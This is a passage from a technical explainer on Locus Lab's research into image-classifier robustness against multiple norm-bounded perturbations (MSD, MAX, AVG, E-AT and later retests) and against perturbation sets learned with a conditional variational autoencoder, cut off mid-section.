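# Locus Lab's work on robustness to multiple and learned perturbation sets

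## Why robustness to one kind of perturbation is not enough

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In images, the best-studied case, an alteration too faint for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer. Research on defences has mostly dealt with one kind of alteration at a time. Researchers fix a definition of "slightly", train a model against alterations that fit it, and then report how robust the model is under that same definition.

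Protection against one kind of change often carries over badly to another. Locus Lab, Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, addressed this problem in two papers. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a single classifier to resist three kinds of small change at once. At the ICLR conference in 2021, Wong and Kolter presented a method that learns realistic changes, such as fog or new lighting, from pairs of examples.

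### Attacks and adversarial training

A perturbation set, also called a "perturbation model" or "threat model", contains all the changed versions of an input that a model must classify the same way as the original. The usual choice is a norm ball, which allows every change δ whose size is at most a radius ε. Three measures of size matter here. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

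Training a model to resist a perturbation set Δ means solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network and θ its weights, xᵢ is a training image with the correct label yᵢ, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging change in the set. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

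For a deep network the inner problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so attackers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each value in the image, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it, and it repeats the whole process dozens of times. The shape of the step depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, up or down, while an ℓ2 step follows the gradient. A pure ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which is so slow that practical versions change several values at a time.

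Adversarial training runs such an attack on each batch of images and updates the weights on the results. The motivation is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs, so it is enough to find the worst δ and train on it. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The method has no formal guarantee, but it has outlasted most of its rivals.

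Robust accuracy measures robustness as the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. It is an upper bound because an attack that nobody ran might have succeeded.

### Three balls that barely resemble each other

CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows how much the allowed changes differ from one norm to another. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. The 2020 paper used radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

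Changing every value by 0.03, the most the ℓ∞ ball allows, gives an ℓ1 size of 0.03 × 3,072, or about 92, and an ℓ2 size of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66. These are far above the ℓ1 limit of 12 and the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The ℓ1 ball allows twelve values to go from fully off to fully on, a change per value more than thirty times larger than the ℓ∞ ball permits. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of the same ℓ1 size would move each value by only 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 ball lies between these extremes but still includes changes that exceed each of the other limits. It allows one value to move by 0.5, which is too large for the ℓ∞ ball, and an even change across all values with an ℓ1 size of nearly 28, which is too large for the ℓ1 ball.

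Training a model on ℓ∞ perturbations exposes it to faint noise across the whole image but not to large changes to a few pixels, so the training objective does not require it to handle those changes.

### What single-norm models lose

Maini and colleagues trained one model per norm on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, where the radii were 0.3, 2.0 and 10. They then attacked every model in all three norms on 1,000 test images, using a broad collection of attacks, most with ten random restarts. The last column below gives union accuracy, the share of images on which no attack in any norm succeeds.

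| Dataset | Trained against | Clean images | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

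The MNIST model with 90.3% robust accuracy in its own norm would have seemed close to solving the problem in a single-norm evaluation, but its robust accuracy falls to 3.7% under the union of perturbation sets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls from 50.7% to 15.6% for the ℓ∞ model and from 61.6% to 27.5% for the ℓ2 model.

The ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10 did quite well under ℓ2 attacks, though, and nearly all of its losses came from ℓ1 attacks. Some robustness also transferred to changes that no attacker had chosen. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions such as noise, blur and compression, an ordinary model scored 66.0%, the ℓ∞ model 75.0% and the ℓ2 model 82.7%, but the ℓ1 model scored only 57.8%.

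### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Unlike the other models, that ℓ1 model fails even in the norm it was trained on. Its accuracy is 69.1% against the ℓ1 version of PGD, which looks like the best single-norm result on CIFAR-10, but it falls to 8.4% against the pointwise attack and 7.9% against all ℓ1 attacks together.

PGD follows the local slope of the loss, so it stalls where that slope is flat or misleading, even though an image that fools the model may lie well inside the ball. This is called gradient masking, and adversarial training can produce it by accident. Training lowers the loss on the examples PGD finds, and it can do this either by making the model robust or by making PGD worse at finding adversarial examples. The standard check is to run gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's predictions. The pointwise attack starts from a noisy image that the model already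 misclassifies and restores values towards the original one by one, as long as the image stays misclassified. The boundary attack also starts from a misclassified image, but moves towards the original along the border between wrong and right predictions.

The best-understood case is the ℓ∞ model on MNIST. The full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that the model's first-layer filters work as thresholds: they output zero until a pixel's brightness passes about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so the model's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 0.3 is real, because they can almost never push a black pixel across the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels well past 0.3 and activate the filters, but the filters have zero slope at a brightness of zero, so the gradient gives no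 information about which pixels PGD should change.

The results fit this account. Their ℓ∞ model kept 66.9% accuracy against a gradient-based ℓ1 attack but only 15.0% against the pointwise attack. In the ℓ2 norm, it kept 78.1% against PGD but only 14.0% against the boundary attack. The model trained for ℓ2 had lower accuracy under ℓ2 PGD (74.7%) but much higher accuracy under all ℓ2 attacks (71.8%, compared with 11.3% for the ℓ∞ model), so testing with PGD alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The ℓ∞ model in the 2020 paper showed the same pattern, with 61.8% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 5.3% under the pointwise attack.

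ℓ1 training can still work on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model at a smaller ℓ1 radius, about 7.8, and it kept 66.2% accuracy under all their ℓ1 attacks, including the pointwise attack. They used a larger network and randomly varied how many of the 3,072 values each attack step changed, from roughly 15 to 600. When they held that number fixed, the model overfitted to the attack. The 2020 paper also varied it, but only between 5 and 20. That narrow range may be part of why its ℓ1 model resisted one attack and little else, though nobody isolated the cause.

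### A proof that two kinds of robustness can exclude each other

These failures could be due to the training methods, but Tramèr and Boneh proved that for one simple classification task, there is a more fundamental limit that better training can't remove.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. Each weak feature alone is nearly useless for predicting y, but their sum is informative. For example, with d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of ±0.02, and the sign of their sum matches y about 98% of the time.

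A classifier can rely on either source, but each is vulnerable to a different kind of perturbation. Small ℓ∞ noise cannot flip x₀, because that takes a change of at least 1 in a single value, but an ℓ1 attacker can make that change. The sum of the weak features is vulnerable to ℓ∞ noise, because shifting every one of them by 2η is a tiny change in the ℓ∞ norm and makes them all point to the wrong label. It is harder for an ℓ1 attacker to flip, because the ℓ1 norm of the same shift grows with √d.

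A classifier that combined the two sources cleverly might seem to escape. The proof rules this out for every possible classifier, given an ℓ∞ radius of 2η and an ℓ1 radius of 2:

1. Let the ℓ∞ attacker shift all the weak features by 2η towards the wrong label. An input with true label +1 now has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
2. Let the ℓ1 attacker flip the sign of x₀, at a cost of 2. An input with true label −1 now also has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
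3. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution, so the classifier answers +1 equally often on both. Whenever that answer is right for the input from step 1, it is wrong for the one from step 2. The mirror-image case works the same way.
4. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and accuracy under the ℓ1 attack therefore add up to exactly 1.

The average of the two accuracies can never exceed 50%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting +1. Stronger attacks within the same radii can only lower this average. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a nearly identical limit for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts of the image, so the conflict is not limited to norm balls.

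The pair acknowledge that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data such as photographs, and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize only that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the toy task. The proof also depends on the radii, which are just large enough for each attacker to flip one source of information completely. For other settings of the same task, they show that a non-linear model can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

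Their experiments also suggest that robustness to one type of perturbation partly conflicts with robustness to another. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the ℓ1 model kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 71.0% for the ℓ∞ model. Training one model against several perturbation types usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with specialists, which are trained on one type alone. For specialists, the conflict between ℓ∞ noise and rotations was much stronger. The CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise kept 8.9% accuracy when an attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels, and the model trained on rotations and shifts kept 0.0% under ℓ∞ noise. Running two specialists side by side does not reliably solve the problem, because the combination may resist neither kind of attack.

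### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work uses better attacks and much larger pretrained networks, but the gap remains. Its size depends heavily on the data and on how one measures it.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest test, covering 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, training loss, fine-tuning method and dataset. Each model was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, then tested on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and common corruptions. The best model stayed above 80% accuracy on every type of perturbation for only two of the six datasets, Caltech101 and a set of satellite images. Those two results are the strongest evidence here that single-norm training is not futile. The highest-scoring combination of network and loss averaged about 66% over all datasets and test conditions, including clean images. Accuracy on clean images tracked accuracy under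 ℓ1 attacks least closely, so it is a poor guide to ℓ1 robustness. The reported accuracies may also overstate robustness, because the appendix describes rotating through the attacks from image to image, which is an easier test than taking the worst of several attacks on each image.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison closer to the 2020 experiments in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, to test a CIFAR-10 network of the same general type that had trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy averaged 31.1% across three norms, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. After ten epochs of fine-tuning against 21 kinds of attack, the average rose to between 52.9% and 54.0%, depending on the method, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. For a CIFAR-100 network that had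 trained on ℓ2 perturbations, the average rose from 19.0% to between 28.6% and 29.9%.

Average accuracy across norms is a more lenient measure than union accuracy, which can be no higher than a model's accuracy in its worst norm. The original CIFAR-10 network's union accuracy was therefore at most 31.1%, and probably well below that. Wang and colleagues give no figures per norm in that comparison, so part of the gain may have required losing some ℓ∞ robustness. In their separate test of short fine-tuning runs, training on ℓ∞ attacks helped somewhat against ℓ2 attacks, while training on ℓ2 attacks made the model worse under ℓ∞. This suggests that such a loss can happen, although the starting network already specialised in ℓ∞ and so had more ℓ∞ robustness to lose. Still, the same network could be made far more robust across norms than single-norm training had made it, and the 2020 paper set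 out to achieve that broader robustness.

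## Training against several norms at once

Maini and colleagues kept the min-max problem of adversarial training and enlarged the set that the attacker searches. Each norm has its own ball with its own radius, and the attacker may pick a change from any of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta_1\cup\Delta_2\cup\Delta_\infty}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

A perturbation is allowed if it fits inside any one of the norm balls, so the loss on each image depends on the norm in which the model is weakest. Extra robustness in ℓ2 cannot make up for a weakness in ℓ1. Union accuracy applies the same standard at test time, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under the attacks in every norm.

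The inner maximization is harder with several norms than with one. PGD uses a step and a projection suited to a single norm, and no norm has the union of the perturbation sets as its ball. The union is not convex, so a point halfway between two allowed perturbations may fall outside it.

Tramèr and Boneh had proposed two ways around this in 2019. MAX runs a separate PGD attack in each ball and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. AVG runs the same attacks but trains on all of the results, which amounts to a different objective:

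$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta_p}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

If every attack found the true worst point in its ball, MAX would solve the union problem exactly. AVG would not, because a model can lower the summed loss by improving in a norm where it is already strong. Both methods run three full attacks per batch, so they take about three times as much compute as training against one norm.

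Maini and colleagues object to MAX and AVG because real attacks are imperfect. They call the separate attacks "myopic" because each one starts from scratch and stays within its own norm ball, so none of the three can follow an ℓ∞ step with an ℓ1 step. They argue that, in practice, MAX and AVG produce models that resist attacks in some norms well but fail in another.

### Multi steepest descent

Multi steepest descent (MSD) replaces the three attacks with one. It keeps a single perturbation δ, which starts at zero, and repeats four operations:

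1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current perturbed image. All three norms share this gradient.
2. For each norm, compute the usual PGD step with that norm's own step size α: plus or minus α on every value for ℓ∞, α·g/‖g‖₂ for ℓ2, and the whole of α on the one value with the largest gradient for ℓ1.
3. Add each step to δ and project the result onto the ball of the same norm. For ℓ∞, the projection clips every value to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. For ℓ1, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every value, stopping at zero, until the sizes add up to ε.
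4. Run the network on the three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.

Training then uses the final δ, after 50 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST.

In practice, each iteration of the ℓ1 attack draws a random whole number k between 5 and 20 and changes k values by α/k each. Maini and colleagues found that this randomness also reduced gradient masking. The attack skips any pixel that is already fully black or white if the step would push it further in that direction, since otherwise the attack can get stuck pushing the same pixel.

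Every candidate lies inside one of the three balls, so MAX could in principle find any perturbation that MSD finds. But MSD can take a different route, such as using an ℓ∞ step to leave a flat region and then concentrating its allowed ℓ1 change on a few pixels. It is still greedy, and the step that raises the loss most does not always lead to the perturbation with the highest loss.

### A two-dimensional example

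Suppose an image has only two values. Let the step sizes for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 be 0.1, 0.12 and 0.15, and the radii 0.3, 0.35 and 0.45. The table gives each candidate and its estimated gain, which is the sum of each gradient value times the move in that value. MSD would instead measure the loss at each candidate.

| Iteration | Current δ | Gradient | ℓ∞ candidate (gain) | ℓ2 candidate (gain) | ℓ1 candidate (gain) |
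|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | **(0.1, 0.1) (0.70)** | (0.072, 0.096) (0.60) | (0, 0.15) (0.60) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 4) | (0.2, 0.2) (0.45) | (0.115, 0.219) (0.48) | **(0.1, 0.25) (0.60)** |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.25) | (0.5, 4) | (0.2, 0.3) (0.25) | (0.104, 0.334) (0.34) | **(0.075, 0.375) (0.49)** |

In the first iteration, both gradient values are large, so the ℓ∞ step increases the loss most because it changes both coordinates at once. In the next iteration, the second gradient value is much larger than the first, so the ℓ1 step increases the loss most because it uses its whole perturbation budget on the second coordinate.

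Projections first take effect in the third iteration. The raw ℓ1 step leads to (0.1, 0.4), whose ℓ1 norm of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.45, so the projection subtracts 0.025 from each value. The result still beats the other candidates. It lies outside both the ℓ∞ ball and the ℓ2 ball, although the attack began with an ℓ∞ step.

### Results in 2020

Maini and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. They tested these networks the same way as the single-norm models, using both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, most with ten random restarts.

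| Dataset | Method | Clean images | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAX | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST | AVG | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

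MSD had the highest union accuracy on both datasets, while the order of MAX and AVG differed between them. On CIFAR-10, AVG did slightly better than MSD under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but its weaker ℓ∞ robustness lowered its union accuracy. MSD's union accuracy of 47.0% is only one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly every image that withstood the ℓ∞ attacks also withstood the others. MSD gave up little ℓ∞ robustness, scoring less than three points below the network trained on ℓ∞ alone.

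MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST the group trained each method with 24 step-size settings and tested the models against PGD in the three norms plus the pointwise attack. MSD exceeded 50% robust accuracy in around 40% of runs, whereas MAX exceeded 40% in only 10% of runs and AVG was even more erratic. Nearly all the models scored above 50% when only gradient-based attacks were counted, so most of the failures were due to gradient masking. Changing the relative step sizes corrected an imbalance between norms in MSD but had little effect on MAX and AVG.

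The group had to change the training problem to get competitive results from MAX and AVG. On MNIST they raised AVG's ℓ1 training radius from 10 to 12. They gave MAX's ℓ1 attack more restarts and stopped its training after four epochs (passes through the training data), because it was drifting towards ℓ∞ robustness. On CIFAR-10 they cut the ℓ2 training radius from 0.5 to 0.3 for both methods. The tests kept the original radii, so these changes should have helped MAX and AVG, and the reported gap was measured with the changes in place.

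A comparison in the appendix is less favourable to MSD. Maini and colleagues compared it with the results Tramèr and Boneh had published for their own models, using a larger CIFAR-10 network and only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks at smaller radii. MSD reached a union accuracy of 63.2%, MAX 61.1% and AVG 59.4%. MSD's lead over MAX was therefore about two points, down from twelve in the main test, when MAX was trained by its inventors. The lead held up better on MNIST, at 65.2% to 52.4%. Neither side used random restarts in this comparison, and these affect the scores. The MNIST model that scored 65.2% here scored 58.4% in the main test.

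### The 2022 retest

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) ran the methods again under stronger attacks. They also added two methods that need less compute because they run only one attack per batch. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random. Their own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞, leaving out ℓ2. In fine-tuning, E-AT picks each norm with a probability proportional to the model's recent error rate under it. If a model fails on 80% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 50% under ℓ∞ attacks, E-AT uses ℓ1 for about 62% of batches.

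One experiment fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for three epochs, starting from a network that had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and had a union accuracy of 7.7%. Other experiments trained networks from scratch. The perturbation radii were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Method | Union after 3 epochs of fine-tuning | Union after full training, ResNet-18 | Union after full training, WideResNet-28-10 | Seconds per epoch, ResNet-18 |
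|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 42.2% | 44.0% | 47.4% | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 306 |
| AVG | 40.6% | 40.1% | 45.1% | 479 |
| SAT | 41.0% | 40.4% | 45.7% | 161 |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 160 |

MSD no longer has an accuracy advantage over MAX on CIFAR-10. The two differ by at most half a point in every column, while repeated runs of the same method varied by up to 0.8 points. MSD's remaining advantage is speed, since it needs only one gradient per iteration for all three norms and took about a third less time than MAX. E-AT took about half as long as MSD, and its accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower.

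MAX may have done better this time because Croce and Hein trained it at the true ℓ2 radius and with Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack. In 2020 it had been weakest against ℓ1 attacks, with 39.4% accuracy, which rose to 48.6% in the retest. The network's activation function and training schedule also differed, and nobody tested the changes separately.

Croce and Hein also attacked the original 2020 model, and its union accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. Their ℓ∞ radius was slightly larger, 0.0314 instead of 0.03, which explains part of the drop. But accuracy under ℓ1 attacks also fell, from 53.0% to 46.5%, at the same ℓ1 radius, so the 2020 attacks had missed some adversarial examples.

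On MNIST, the stronger attacks cut MSD's union accuracy from 58.4% to 48.7%, but they cut AVG's to 21.1% and MAX's to 20.3%. The test reused the 2020 models, so it confirms that those particular MAX and AVG models were fragile but doesn't show whether better training could have fixed them. SAT, which used a stronger ℓ1 attack during training, averaged 53.9% with the same architecture, well ahead of MSD.

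### Why two norms can cover three

E-AT is based on a geometric argument about linear classifiers, which divide the space of images with a flat boundary. If such a classifier is correct everywhere in the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball, both balls lie on the same side of the boundary, and so does every line segment between them. The classifier is therefore robust on the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both.

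In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond. When neither contains the other, their union is a star with notches, which the hull fills in. The notches are deep for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A change that moves one value by just over 8/255 and spreads slightly more than the remaining ℓ1 budget over all the others lies outside both balls, but its ℓ2 length is only about 0.22. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union therefore has a radius of about 0.22, well below the required 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of roughly √(ε₁ε∞), just over 0.6. So for a linear classifier, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness at these radii already includes ℓ2 robustness at 0.5.

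The same geometry accounts for something odd in MSD's training runs. Croce and Hein counted which step MSD chose and found that ℓ∞ steps were the most common, ℓ1 steps were three to four times rarer, and ℓ2 steps almost never won. MAX showed the same pattern. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, the most an attacker can gain in each ball is ε∞‖g‖₁, ε₂‖g‖₂ or ε₁‖g‖∞. Since ‖g‖₂² is never larger than ‖g‖₁·‖g‖∞,

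$$\varepsilon_2\|g\|_2\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}}\ \max\big(\varepsilon_\infty\|g\|_1,\ \varepsilon_1\|g\|_\infty\big).$$

At the CIFAR-10 radii the fraction is about 0.81, so the ℓ2 attack can gain at most 81% of what the better of the other two gains. The same inequality holds for step sizes. In the two-dimensional example the fraction is 0.12/√(0.1 × 0.15), or 0.98, so before projection the ℓ2 step could nearly match the gain of the better of the other two steps but could not exceed it.

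Deep networks are not linear, though common designs are piecewise linear, so the argument is only a rule of thumb for them. Experiments support it at these radii. The fully trained E-AT ResNet-18 was not trained on ℓ2 attacks, yet it had 66.4% accuracy under them, compared with 65.9% for MSD and 68.7% for a network trained on ℓ2 alone. Croce and Hein also varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii while holding their product fixed. The radius of the largest ℓ2 ball that fits in the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but ℓ2 robustness hardly changed, as expected from the hull argument.

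The 2020 paper contained an early hint of this. When Maini and colleagues dropped ℓ2 from MSD's training on MNIST, accuracy fell by only 2 points under ℓ2 PGD and 1 point under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ PGD. They concluded that including ℓ2 had helped against all three norms, but in light of the hull argument, the small size of the loss is more striking. MNIST is also a harder case for the argument. The hull there covers an ℓ2 radius of only about 1.7 and the test used 2.0, so some loss was to be expected. PGD alone probably understated it. Under the stronger attacks of 2022, E-AT, which doesn't train on ℓ2, averaged 56.4% in ℓ2 on MNIST, while SAT, which does, averaged 65.7%.

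E-AT does worse when the mismatch is larger. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 results with the ℓ2 radius raised to 1.5 and the other radii unchanged. E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, limited entirely by its ℓ2 accuracy, while Tramèr and Boneh's method reached 35.6%. In a second setting, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the hull covers an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.3, yet E-AT matched Tramèr and Boneh's method under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. Leaving ℓ2 out of training can therefore work somewhat beyond the range the argument covers, but not at three times the usual ℓ2 radius.

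### Larger networks and unfamiliar attacks

Brief fine-tuning made it practical to use networks that would take a great deal of compute to train against three norms from scratch. Croce and Hein took one of the strongest ℓ∞ models of the time, a very large WideResNet trained with extra data, and fine-tuned it with E-AT for three epochs. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. The final union accuracy was about seven points higher than MAX or MSD achieved on a ResNet-18, a much bigger difference than any between the three leading training methods. One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, produced the first models for that dataset with reported robustness to all three norms. The best had a union accuracy of 26.7%.

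Training on several norms also improved robustness to some attacks outside those norms. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 models against eight such attacks, including stickers, altered borders, simulated snow and elastic distortion. MSD withstood all eight on 12.9% of images, MAX on 15.3% and E-AT on 15.9%, compared with 8.6% for the best single-norm model. But when an attacker optimised simulated fog, MSD kept only 34.6% accuracy, while a network with no adversarial training kept 47.3%. This suggests that norm balls are a poor approximation of some realistic changes.

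### MSD as a baseline in 2026

Recent work has mostly moved towards running one attack per batch. Wang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning covers 21 kinds of attack, compare their method with SAT and E-AT. With that many attacks, MSD would have to try 21 steps at every iteration. It also requires all attacks to act on one shared perturbation, which does not suit an attack that adjusts simulated fog settings. Wang and colleagues' method treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, the standard model of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. An attack scores higher if training on it has recently lowered its own loss quickly or seems to have lowered the losses of other attacks, and rarely used attacks get a bonus.

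The idea of training on the two extreme norms has also spread. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, by training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 only and testing against the union of all three norms. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best union accuracy was 40.4% for plain stochastic gradient descent, 39.3% for Muon and 36.5% for AdamW. That four-point spread is larger than the gap between MSD and E-AT in the 2022 retest, so comparisons of multi-norm methods need to hold the optimizer fixed. Jin and colleagues also leave MSD out of their comparison. Their best CIFAR-10 result adds a penalty on correlated weights to a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh. The penalty raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at the 2/255 setting and from 37.1% to 37.5% at the harder setting.

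MSD is more central to *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which uses it as both a baseline and a component. Zhang and Wang train one network against ℓ1 perturbations and another against ℓ∞, then use MSD to train a path of intermediate networks between them. They combine several specialists from this path into one model, which routes each input to a suitable specialist at certain layers, and fine-tune that model with MSD. On CIFAR-100, the combined model reached a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for plain MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 39.7% and 35.8%.

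The CIFAR-100 lead may not be real. Zhang and Wang also ran an ℓ∞ attack that steers inputs towards the ℓ1 specialist and then makes it misclassify them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under this attack was 14.6%, lower than the model's reported union accuracy and slightly lower than MSD's. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 38.2%, still higher than MSD's.

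## Learning a perturbation set from examples

Multi-norm training requires a mathematical definition of every perturbation set in advance. Norm balls are easy to define, but nobody has a formula for all the ways fog can cover a street or a lamp can light a room. Fog changes almost every pixel by a large amount, so a norm ball large enough to contain the foggy version of a photograph would also contain a vast number of images that no weather could produce.

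Examples of such changes are much easier to get than a definition. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same street in fog. On these pairs they train a generator g, a network that takes an image x and a latent vector z, which is a list of numbers describing a change, and outputs a changed image. The learned perturbation set for x contains every image the generator can output while z stays within a ball of radius ε:

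$$\mathcal S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The set is an ℓ2 ball in latent space, though its shape in pixel space may be complicated, so attacks and defences built for norm balls still apply. The pairs need no class labels, and nobody has to describe the change, but each pair must show the same subject twice, which rules out most ordinary photo collections.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

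Wong and Kolter's generator is one part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks:

- The encoder takes both images and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors, with mean μ(x̃, x) and standard deviation σ(x̃, x) in each dimension. These are the latent vectors that could account for the change from x to x̃.
- The prior network takes only x and outputs another normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). These are the latent vectors to expect when x̃ is unknown.
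- The decoder is the generator g, which turns x and a latent vector into an image.

Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the changed image given the original:

$$\log p(\tilde x\mid x)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{q(z\mid \tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p(z | x) is the prior. Raising the expectation is equivalent to lowering the squared error between the decoder's image and x̃. The KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior, and subtracting it encourages the two to be close. This matters because x̃ is available only for the training pairs, so for a new image only the prior can be used to find the useful latent vectors.

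The prior also shifts and stretches the latent ball for each image. The ball contains standardised vectors u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, and the generator first converts each one to z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, dimension by dimension. With two latent dimensions, prior means of 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the ball becomes an ellipse centred at (1, 0) that extends 0.5ε from its centre along the first dimension and 2ε along the second. The radius ε therefore measures distance in standard deviations under the prior, so it has the same meaning for every image.

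In a walk-through of the method, Locus Lab explains that its variational autoencoder largely avoids the blurry images such models are known for, because the decoder receives the original image and only has to learn how to change it.

### Two tests of quality

A norm ball contains exactly the changes its definition allows, but a learned perturbation set might miss real changes or include unrealistic ones. Wong and Kolter propose a test for each of these problems.

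The *necessary subset* test asks whether the set contains a close match for a real changed image. A set passes with error τ if

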